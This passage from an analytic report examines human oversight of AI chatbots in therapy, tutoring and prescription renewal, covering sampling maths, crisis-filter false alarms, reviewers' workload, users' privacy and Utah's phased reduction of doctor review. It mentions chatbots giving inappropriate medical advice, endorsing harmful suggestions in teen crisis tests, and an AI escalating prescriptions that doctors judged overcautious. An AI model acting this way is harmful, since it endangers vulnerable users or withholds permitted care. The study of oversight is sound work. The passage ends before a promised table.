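| Sampled reading of logs | Lasting harm to someone in the sample, if staff can identify and contact them | The faults themselves, by changing the system |

The scoping review found only a few mental health chatbots with continuing human oversight, while most other studies reported no human monitoring during use. Loose definitions can make oversight look more common than it is. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* found some form of oversight in 15 of 24 reports on chatbots that support cancer patients. That count includes experts who only helped develop a chatbot or check its content, so clinicians did not necessarily monitor all 15.

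### Reading Therabot's messages after it sent them

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a randomised trial of Therabot, an AI therapist that researchers at the college built and tested. In the trial, 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder got access to Therabot, and 104 others with the same conditions did not. Users had four weeks of daily prompts and could then continue without prompts for another four. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%.

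Staff checked all of Therabot's replies, but only after it had sent them, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. They contacted participants to correct any inappropriate replies. The scoping review calls this the most rigorous "human-in-the-loop" approach it found. In Baum and Laux's terms, however, the staff were not in the loop, because Therabot could answer without them.

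Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot, Therabot. Some of those replies gave medical advice, which a patient could have acted on before the correction arrived. When a patient expresses suicidal thoughts, the urgent task is to get them help, which staff can still do after Therabot has replied. Therabot also displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

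About 95% of the users wrote to Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each. Staff stepped in about once for every 900 of the roughly 26,000 messages. In tests of earlier versions, more than two years before the trial, over 90% of replies followed good therapeutic practice. If even 1% of the replies in the trial had fallen short, that would be about 260 replies, but staff made 13 corrections. Therabot may have improved a great deal, or staff may have corrected only the more serious faults.

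The trial can't show how much harm the staff prevented, because nobody used Therabot without them. If a service had 10,000 patients who wrote as much as the trial's users, its staff would have 2.6 million messages to follow. Therabot's users wrote more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night, and Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Dartmouth that the team had to be ready to intervene, possibly right away. A large service would probably need software to choose which conversations its staff read.

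### How well software spots a crisis

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Four of the paper's six authors work for the company. Ash has two safeguards, a language model designed to respond to risk and a separate classifier that scans for it. For the audit, another language model checked every conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that this model had flagged but the classifier had not.

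| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings needed for the judge to flag one | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as showing risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but Ash's language model still gave crisis resources in 77 of them, so the two safeguards together worked much better than the classifier alone. Among the conversations that the judge flagged, the classifier caught at most 85% of real cases (456 of 536). The share could be lower because clinicians did not check whether all 456 were real.

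Some people describe self-harm in ways that software can easily miss. One Ash user used a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to doing it. The classifier did not react to later messages that contained only the code. *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives* cites a test in which therapy and companion chatbots endorsed harmful suggestions in nearly a third of teenage crisis scenarios. Some of the chatbots failed to recognise metaphors for self-harm. A school that relies on an AI tutor to report signs of self-harm would have the same problem.

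Staff can set software to flag more doubtful cases, but then they have more false alarms to read. In September, clinicians found no risk in 84% of the conversations they read. In December, under a stricter rule for flagging, this fell to 49%, and they had a quarter as many conversations to read. A stricter rule can also miss real cases. To check for this, Stamatis and colleagues looked at the 318 September conversations that only one or two readings had flagged, and found none in which Ash had failed to give crisis resources to someone at risk.

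The choice of model also affects the workload. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares three language models as judges of the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged a possible crisis in 16.2% of them, Gemini in 12.0% and GPT-5 in 10.7%. Staff at a service that used Claude would therefore have about 50% more flagged items to read than staff at one that used GPT-5. Measured against a psychologist's judgments, the models raised false alarms more often than they missed a crisis. *aipsy-judge* argues that this balance is acceptable because a false alarm only requires a second look.

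Second looks add up when real crises are rare. Let *p* be the share of conversations that involve a crisis, *s* the share of those that the software catches (its sensitivity), and *c* the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone (its specificity). Then:

share of alerts that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide risk. The filter missed four cases and raised 17 false alarms. These figures imply that about 14% of the test items involved suicide and that 87.5% of the alerts were correct. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 conversations, assuming the filter performs as well on real conversations as it did on the test items.

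| Share that involve suicide risk | Real cases | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1,400 | 1,354 | 189 | 88% |
| 1% | 100 | 97 | 218 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | 220 | 4% |

Clinicians who read a random sample of Ash's conversations found that 1% involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which is close to the middle row. The last row might suit an AI maths tutor, though that figure is a guess. At that rate, 24 of every 25 alerts a teacher received would be false.

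Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after many false ones. If a filter catches 97% of cases but the teacher starts to dismiss a fifth of the real alerts along with the false ones, only about 77% of the pupils concerned are protected. Raising the alert threshold would give her less to read, but the filter would miss more pupils.

Small trials provide little evidence on how quickly alert fatigue develops in a service that sends hundreds of alerts, because their staff receive few and can easily keep up. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert and none required a phone call, but the pilot had excluded people with suicidal thoughts. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of a chatbot for student group therapy, therapists were ready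 to receive alerts about harmful content but got none.

When a chatbot detects a crisis, someone who can help also has to find out about it. The audit of Ash counted a case as a success if the chatbot gave the number for the American crisis line, 988, or similar information. The user still had to make the call, and the audit did not establish how many did. Therabot's staff could contact patients directly. Parents and pupils in England who want a school's AI to flag signs of danger may expect something closer to this, which requires someone to be on duty when a pupil writes at 11 p.m.

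### How many conversations to read

A crisis filter will not notice an AI tutor that explains probability wrongly. To find faults that nobody has programmed software to look for, people have to read ordinary conversations. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations and reviewers read *n* different conversations chosen at random, the chance that they see it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

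Each conversation has a 1 − *p* chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that all *n* are free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This formula assumes that the full set of conversations is very large. If reviewers read a substantial part of the set, they are slightly more likely to find the fault.

The eight Saarland University tutors who worked with a statistics assistant had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. Faas and colleagues do not specify whether this minimum applied to each tutor or to the whole group. Over 12 weeks, the group had to cover at least 480 conversations if it applied to each tutor, but only 60 if it applied to the group.

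| Conversations read | Fault in 5% of conversations | Fault in 1% | Fault in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (one week, if five was the total) | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 40 (one week, if five was per tutor) | 87% | 33% | 4% |
| 60 (12 weeks, if five was the total) | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 480 (12 weeks, if five was per tutor) | over 99.9% | 99% | 38% |

If the minimum was per tutor, the team would almost certainly have seen a fault affecting 1% of conversations by the end of the course, but would have had only a one-in-three chance of seeing it in any given week. Many students could have encountered it before anyone noticed. The team would probably never have seen a fault affecting one conversation in 1,000.

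The real chances were probably different, because the tutors chose what to read. If they preferred long chats, they would miss a fault that mostly occurred in short ones. Two tutors might also read the same chat, or read a faulty answer without recognising the fault. If they recognised it only half the time, their chance of finding a 1% fault in 480 conversations would be 91% instead of 99%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how common a fault is likely to be when reviewers find no examples of it. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers read 480 random conversations without seeing a fault, they can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about 0.6% of all conversations.

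Stamatis and colleagues used the rule of three to check their AI judge. Clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing the judge's verdicts. Six showed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures among the 600, the rule puts the failure rate below 0.5% of all conversations. That still allows up to 100 failures among the 20,000, many more than the three the audit found.

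Six cases are also too few to show how reliably Ash responds to people at risk. With six successes out of six, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 54%. The audit's 80 confirmed cases are more informative, but they include only people whose distress the judge had detected.

### When reviewers redo the AI's work

All this reading requires people to keep paying attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people from psychology and computer science who had grading experience. Working in groups of three, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the work and designed a better interface on paper.

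Most graders began by grading every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and often frustrating because they were doing their old job with an extra step, and some felt useless or bored. They later preferred to check cases where a mistake was likely or would matter most, such as tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students just below the pass mark.

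The purpose of the checking affected how people felt about it. Two participants in the same group were correcting the same system. One looked for marks that the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking points away from students. The other tried to stop students from failing because of an AI error and had a better experience.

The participants wanted to understand their own role and how the AI reached its marks, to contribute meaningfully, and to talk with other people doing the work. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each test because it would have encouraged them to grade everything again. Others added reminders to stop after a certain time. One group sketched a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors.

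Some groups also wanted to chat with the AI as they would with a colleague, which could make the work more pleasant but might lead reviewers to trust it too much. The workshops don't show whether any of these ideas improve oversight, because participants worked for only 20 minutes and never used the interfaces they drew.

### Three months with a statistics assistant

The later Saarland study tested similar ideas in a real job. The eight tutors were advanced students who also taught weekly tutorials and graded exercises. The 159 students used the assistant to work through exercises and had 2,493 interactions with it during the course, too many for anyone to review properly as they happened.

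Faas and colleagues had one researcher sit in on the tutors' weekly meetings. They also ran workshops after six and 12 weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The researchers were studying what the work was like, so they did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

By the sixth week, tutors were calling the task "tiring", "boring" and "tedious". They had to read whole conversations, many of them long and similar, and keep writing much the same feedback. They could manage the workload and organise it as they liked, but the task seemed pointless. One tutor complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Over the weeks, tutors brought up the task less often in their meetings.

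In week nine, the researchers made six changes, five to the review software and one to the assistant itself.

| Change | What it did | What tutors made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select chats by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control, though the work stayed repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat and a comment for the other tutors | It created "a sense of community" |
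| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but they wanted comments sooner and more often |
| Save for later | Kept a chat for another time | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect chats to talk over with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Sent a message to the student's inbox | Some used it to correct problems more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| Change to the assistant | Revised the assistant's instructions in response to tutors' feedback | It made the purpose clearer, but they wanted changes to continue |

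The filter and peer sharing helped most. The filter let tutors find chats that interested them, which made the work more stimulating but their sample less random. A team could avoid this conflict by assigning each tutor a few random chats and letting them choose the rest. Peer sharing met an existing need, since tutors had already been passing anonymised chats around in private channels.

Student messaging let a tutor who found during a later review that the assistant had misled a student correct the misunderstanding, perhaps before the exam, without learning the student's name. Without messaging, the tutor could only help improve the assistant for others.

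Between the two workshops, seven tutors' questionnaire ratings of their mastery of the task rose and the eighth's stayed the same. However, all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable than before, despite praising peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing made tutors more aware of how little contact the task involved. The ratings can't show what the changes caused, because there were only eight tutors and they used the new features for only about three weeks. The end of term may also have made any extra task feel heavier.

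All eight tutors continued to doubt whether their feedback mattered. They had good reason, since the team used it to change the assistant only once. The assistant's new instructions were to keep explanations of context short and give less away in its hints. At least one tutor noticed the difference, but later feedback led to no more changes. The tutors needed someone to act on what they wrote, which a better screen could not have provided.

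The lecturer's caution about the quality of their feedback was reasonable. Tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed having criticised it for opposite things in different chats. They asked for common guidance to get everyone "on the same page". Faas and colleagues argue that software can display a standard or help tutors discuss one, but someone has to decide what the standard is. The teaching team, for example, would need to decide how much of a solution a hint may reveal. A clinic would similarly have to decide when a chatbot should stop talking about a patient's low mood and call a therapist.

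## What monitoring costs the people monitored

The tutors at Saarland University could improve the statistics assistant only by reading what students had typed to it. Supervisors of any conversational AI must likewise read people's messages to judge its replies, because a reply such as "that sounds reasonable" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the patient or pupil has just written. Software can screen the messages first, but it still processes every one, and staff still see those it flags.

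Monitoring the skin program causes less trouble, because a patient who photographs a mole usually expects a doctor to look at the picture. But a patient who tells a chatbot that she has started drinking again may have chosen it because she thought no doctor would find out.

### The argument from candour

People may say less if they believe someone is reading. A counselling chatbot can't respond to drinking that a patient hides, and an AI tutor can't clear up a confusion that a pupil is too embarrassed to admit. Monitoring could therefore help supervisors catch more bad replies but make the good ones less useful. It could also hide the cases supervisors most want to find, since people in serious trouble often have the most reason to keep quiet.

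*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1973 study in which people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly on a computer than face to face. It also cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, who found that people disclosed more personal information to computers, especially about things that were illegal, unethical or stigmatised. But a computer questionnaire differs from a conversation with a doctor in many ways, so to find out whether the listener matters, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and change only who people think is listening.

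### Who is behind the screen

Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults to talk with SimSensei, an animated interviewer on a screen. It began with easy questions, such as where the person was from, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended on something cheerful. The researchers told some participants that AI ran the interviewer, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing its lines. They told everyone that the system preserved their anonymity and that nobody else would be in the room.

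Separately, the researchers varied whether a person or software actually chose the interviewer's responses. Some participants who thought they were talking to a computer therefore had a human listener.

| Average score | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person | Really a person | Really software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged badly | 16.5 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Managing the impression they made | 56.3 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |
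| How usable they found the system | 72.5 | 68.5 | 73.9 | 67.2 |

Participants who believed a computer ran the interviewer were less afraid of being judged and tried less to look good. Whether a computer or a person actually ran it made no significant difference on either measure. People did find the interviewer easier to use when a person ran it, probably because the software made more mistakes. One participant complained about the listeners in the other room: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

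The effects of belief were modest, about a third of a standard deviation based on the reported test statistics. The paper gives 0.75 for fear, which doesn't match the means it reports. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the participants, mostly for answering incorrectly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. If the people who doubted the story were unusually wary, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

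All these scores come from questionnaires, so they show how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. A fuller journal article on the experiment includes evidence of behaviour. According to its abstract, quoted by Hatmaker in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, people who believed they were interacting with a computer showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

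The listener in this experiment was watching live, with sound and video. A tutor who reads typed messages a week later, without names, may inhibit people less. But the promise of anonymity did not remove the effect, so taking names off a log may not put everyone at ease.

### Soldiers and a psychiatrist

*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study, compared American soldiers' answers to three questions about post-traumatic stress on an official health form, on an anonymous version of the form and in an interview with a virtual human. Soldiers complete the official form after a deployment, and it goes into their military record. Many fear they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms.

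The 24 National Guard members in the main analysis reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. In a second study of 126 soldiers and veterans, the averages were 1.05 on the anonymous form and 1.21 in the interview. This smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap was clearer among people who had scored low on a separate symptom checklist, who reported 0.17 symptoms on the form and 0.53 in the interview.

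Lucas and colleagues told nobody that a person was watching, so their study does not replicate the first experiment. The anonymous form and the interview were both private, so the difference between them may have come from the interviewer's friendly manner, her open-ended questions, or the fact that people always completed the anonymous form first. The comparison between the official and anonymous forms bears most directly on monitoring, and with 24 people it showed no significant difference. Lucas and colleagues cite an earlier and much larger comparison by Warner and colleagues, which found two to four times as many mental health symptoms on anonymous forms. Soldiers were probably reacting to what the army could do with their answers as well as to the thought of someone reading them.

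People don't always disclose less when a professional becomes involved. In *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021), 47 students in Japan talked with a chatbot every day for four weeks. It asked about their mood and, every other day, about sensitive matters such as family, money and depression. After three weeks, the chatbot introduced a psychiatrist and asked whether they would share their earlier answers with him. Students reviewed two or three answers a day and could edit them or refuse to share them. They kept telling the chatbot as much about themselves as before.

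The conditions favoured this result. The students knew from the start that the research team would see their conversations, so there was no unobserved period for comparison. Lee also screened out people with severe distress. Still, the dissertation suggests that patients can accept monitoring by a named professional if they know what the professional will see and can keep things from that person. In another of Lee's studies, users followed a chatbot's journaling guidance more readily when a human expert supported it, but some became less willing to continue practising afterwards.

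### What pupils will let an AI tutor know

Pupils also care about which information someone collects. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), surveyed 330 pupils in grades 7 to 11 at three Chinese secondary schools. They asked about an AI maths tutor that notices when a pupil is stuck and offers help unasked. About 61% found such help mostly or completely acceptable and 8% did not. The pupils then ticked the kinds of data that the tutor could use:

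| Data | Share of pupils willing |
|---|---|
| The steps they took to solve a problem | 74.5% |
| The mistakes they often make | 73.0% |
| How long they have been stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

Li and colleagues interpret this as a distinction between monitoring pupils' work and monitoring the pupils themselves. A maths tutor would normally see a wrong step in an equation. Attention is more personal. Pupils were also less likely to want the tutor to step in when they were distracted (23%) than when they were stuck midway through a problem (74%). Many already had their own ways of dealing with distraction, such as taking a break or putting on music. One pupil objected to an AI trying to "discover whether your personal emotions are suitable for studying".

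The pupils may draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable monitoring differently in practice. They were judging a description, and some may have pictured a camera following their eyes while others pictured software that detects when typing stops. They didn't have to give anything up by refusing, and they came from one region of China, where views of authority and privacy may differ from those elsewhere. They were also asked about what the AI could use, rather than what their teachers could see. A pupil who is happy for software to detect that she keeps confusing numerators and denominators may not want her teacher to receive a list of every mistake, especially if the teacher also grades her.

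A teacher can check much of an AI tutor's work using the data pupils mind least. For example, to see whether the tutor explained fractions wrongly, a teacher needs the problem, the pupil's steps and the tutor's reply, while records of the pupil's attention would add little.

Education specialists describe a similar trade-off. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2025 workshop in Germany about human agency, meaning people's capacity to make informed choices and control what happens to them. Participants said that oversight can protect agency by making AI more transparent and accountable, but can also restrict it through excessive monitoring and rigid rules. Effective oversight often requires extensive data collection, and Viberg and colleagues note the worry that technology companies could misuse the data. The participants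 were researchers, so the report is evidence of expert opinion rather than of how monitoring affects pupils.

### When a school scans everything

A school that wants to find pupils in danger may scan their messages, documents and AI chats for signs of self-harm or violence. Someone must then read the alerts and decide whether to call a counsellor, a parent or, if nobody else is available, the police. At each step, more people learn what the pupil wrote, and the pupil has less control over what happens next.

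The number of false alarms looks different from the pupil's side. If software correctly leaves alone a share *c* of harmless chats, the chance that it wrongly flags a pupil at least once in *n* chats is:

1 − *c*^*n*

The table compares the suicide-risk filter from the previous section (*c* = 97.8%) with a hypothetical one that raises a tenth as many false alarms. In both cases, the pupil never writes anything worrying.

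| Harmless chats | Wrongly flagged at least once, *c* = 97.8% | Wrongly flagged at least once, *c* = 99.78% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2% |
| 50 | 67% | 10% |
| 100 | 89% | 20% |

With the first filter, most pupils who use the tutor regularly would eventually have an adult read a chat that contained nothing wrong. The formula treats every chat as equally likely to cause a false alarm, but the same pupils would probably trigger them repeatedly, such as one writing a story about a suicide.

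A pupil loses some privacy in a false alarm even if the counsellor closes the alert at once, and a visit from a police officer could be frightening. Afterwards, the pupil may avoid the subject or discuss it with a chatbot that the school can't monitor, some of which don't require an account. The school's records would then show fewer worrying messages, which staff could mistake for an improvement.

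### Health chats outside the clinic

People who confide in commercial chatbots often misjudge who can use what they write. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which many users believed that laws such as HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, protected their chats. Such laws don't cover most of these services, and companies may use the conversations to train their models.

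People may therefore confide in chatbots partly because they overestimate how private the conversations are. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes a finding by Sundar and colleagues that people disclosed more to a chatbot than to a human because they thought a machine would handle the information more securely. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said that they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. One had talked at length about their father's death with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

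Kwesi and colleagues audited 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy and security controls. They then asked 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support how each control would affect their willingness to confide. Being able to delete conversations or data helped most. People had more trouble understanding technical protections, such as having chats processed on their own device, and many doubted that any control would work as promised.

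None of the nine controls directly lets users choose whether the company's staff may read a chat. Opting out of training keeps a conversation out of the next model, but someone could still read it during a safety review. The audit of Ash depended on such reading. Users benefit from this work, but they can't weigh that benefit against their privacy unless they know people may read their chats.

American states have begun to regulate these services. Kwesi and colleagues report that California requires suicide-prevention protocols and disclosure for AI chatbots, New York requires notifications for AI companions, and Illinois and Nevada have banned AI from providing mental health treatment. By their account, these laws don't cover much of the emotional support people seek from general-purpose chatbots. Requiring a chatbot to respond to suicidal messages also doesn't settle whether an employee,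 a teacher or a parent should see them.

### Parents as readers

The listeners in the experiments were strangers to the people who confided. But a parent can take away a phone, confront a friend or object to a relationship, and may be the person the chat is about. So a teenager could reasonably hold back more from a parent than from an unseen researcher, though the experiments didn't test that.

Parental access can mean reading whole transcripts, receiving alerts about danger, or seeing only how long a child used the chatbot and for which subjects. Most American parents in the polls described earlier wanted both alerts and transcripts, while some English pupils wanted the final say over their own data. An alert lets a parent help in an emergency without exposing a 15-year-old's questions about contraception or sexuality. Full transcripts might reveal a problem the software missed, but only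 until the teenager starts confiding elsewhere.

The balance is different for younger children, because an eight-year-old is less able to recognise a bad answer or find another adult, and parents already supervise much of what children that age do.

### Why someone may need to know

Privacy can also leave a person alone with a system that responds badly. In January 2026, according to Kwesi and colleagues, Character.AI settled the first wave of lawsuits alleging that companion chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. A settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, but parents who have lost a child to suicide have a strong complaint if the child told a chatbot about a plan to die and no adult heard of it.

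Kwesi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about one in 800 of the service's weekly users at the time. A clinician who learned of such a plan would try to keep the patient safe, even if the patient had wanted it kept secret. Parents may reasonably ask why a child who tells a chatbot instead should lose that protection.

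Some loss of candour may be a price worth paying. Let *h* be the share of people who would have confided in a chatbot but stay silent because of monitoring. Let *a* be the chance that monitoring brings an adult's help to someone who does confide, and *q* the chance that a person who confides would otherwise seek help alone, for instance by calling a crisis line that the chatbot suggested. Without monitoring, a share *q* of these people get help. With it, the share is (1 − *h*)(*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*). Monitoring gets help to more people if:

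*h* < 1 − *q* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*)

The table shows how many people could fall silent before monitoring did more harm than good by this measure. The 77% comes from the earlier example of a good filter whose alerts a tired teacher sometimes dismisses. The 20% might apply to a school where nobody reads alerts in the evening.

| Would seek help alone | Largest tolerable *h* if adults help 77% | Largest tolerable *h* if adults help 20% |
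|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 64% |
| 20% | 75% | 44% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |

Monitoring can still do more good than harm after a large loss of candour if adults respond reliably, but a much smaller loss cancels the benefit if they don't. The calculation is biased against monitoring because it assumes that people who stay silent get no help from anyone, and biased in its favour because it assumes that the help does good. The experiments don't provide a value for *h*, because a two-point rise on a scale of fear can't be converted into the number of people who would say nothing.

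This defence applies to emergencies, but 99% of the conversations in the random sample from Ash showed no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If staff read everything, the people in those conversations give up as much privacy as people in an emergency and get much less in return.

### Reading less

Several arrangements let supervisors check an AI while reading less or knowing less about the user.

| Arrangement | What people read | What they may miss |
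|---|---|---|
| Anonymised logs | Ordinary chats without names | The chance to reach someone in danger |
| Flagged passages only | What the software selects | Faults that nobody programmed it to look for |
| Sharing by choice | What the user passes on | Whatever the user hides or doesn't recognise as a mistake |
| Early deletion | Recent chats | Faults that come to light later |

Reviewers can use anonymised logs to judge how well an AI teaches, because they don't need to know who asked each question. But removing names may not hide who the writers are. Kwesi and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred personal attributes from ordinary text with up to 85% accuracy, even when writers had tried to disguise themselves. A teacher who knows her class may recognise a student from one remark about a sick brother. Reviewers from another school would be less likely to recognise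 anyone.

If staff read only flagged passages, most chats are never seen by a person. The first SimSensei experiment gives some reason to think that people mind software less than a human audience, but its participants believed that nobody was observing them. Being monitored by software that can alert a teacher may feel more like being watched by the teacher. Staff can also limit what an alert reveals, for example by reading the flagged message first and opening the rest of the chat only if they need it to judge the danger.

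Sharing by choice worked for Lee's students, who decided which answers the psychiatrist would see. It would work better for helping patients prepare for appointments than for catching errors, because a patient who believes a chatbot's wrong advice has no reason to report it.

Users in the survey valued deletion more than any other control, but it conflicts with after-the-fact review. If a patient deletes a chat right away, nobody can later discover that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. A service could keep chats for a short, stated period and then erase them. That would give reviewers time to work but would disappoint users who want their chats gone immediately.

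Each arrangement also requires a decision about what to tell users. Participants in the SimSensei experiment responded to who they believed was listening, regardless of who actually was, so a service could preserve candour by monitoring in secret. But it would then be leading people to reveal things they might have withheld had they known, and anyone who found out would have good reason to distrust later promises of privacy.

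Being open about monitoring can make people more guarded. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of a privacy panel inside a chatbot, seven participants said they had become more careful about what they submitted. One had begun to remove or fake private details where possible. That does little harm when someone wants help with an email, but a patient who invents an age or leaves out a medicine could get the wrong advice. A notice that staff "may review conversations" gives her little help in deciding what to share. She could decide better if the chatbot told her that a nurse reads messages about self-harm within the hour, that reviewers see other chats without names, and that her employer and family see nothing.

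## Withdrawing review step by step

Checking an AI's outputs takes staff time and gives its users less privacy, so clinics and schools have reason to check less once a system has a good record. They can cut back in stages, with people first approving every output, then reviewing outputs after release, and finally reading only a sample while the system acts alone.

The US state of Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Doctronic, a company whose chatbot gives medical advice, began renewing Utahns' prescriptions in December 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). Its AI questions the patient and recommends whether to renew. Doctors approve every renewal at first, but under the state's plan they would eventually see only a small share.

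### How the Utah pilot works

American law generally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive such rules for companies testing new AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, sets the terms for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

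A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software identifies the medicine and dose and compares them with the records of Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise, the AI asks whether the medicine is working, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

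The agreement also limits what the AI may do. The AI can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it can renew only about 190 listed medicines. It must escalate cases that are complex or fall outside the guidelines, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Part 3C of the company's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, describes how review would decrease.

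| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Prior approval |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | After-the-fact review |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter | After-the-fact review of a sample |

The biggest change for patients comes at the start of phase two, when they can collect renewed medicine without a doctor approving the renewal first. A doctor who reviews the renewal afterwards may notice that the medicine interacts badly with another drug, but the agreement sets no deadline for this review, so the patient may already have taken the medicine for days. The pharmacist could still stop the renewal, but the agreement does not require anyone to show the pharmacist what the patient told the AI.

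In phase three, a doctor would read at most one renewal in ten. A patient with a 30-day supply might finish it before the monthly review.

### When the first phase ends

Accounts differ on how many cases doctors must approve. The agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The agreement lists at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health, so a per-class rule would require at least 2,250 approvals.

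The pilot's progress fits the stricter rule better. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September. If the limit were 250 patients in total, the pilot would probably have reached phase two by then. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, however, describes a pilot in which doctors still had to approve every renewal.

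Under the stricter rule, at most nine classes could have reached 250 requests each from the 2,317 made, and only if patients had spread them almost evenly across classes. If only the requests the AI completed count, which were fewer than 600, at most two classes could have reached 250.

The state may also have chosen to keep Doctronic in phase one, since the agreement lets officials amend the plan in writing or end the pilot at any time. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that the company still expected in July to move soon to fully automated renewals.

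### How often doctors agreed with the AI

The state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to doctors, who considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 cases.

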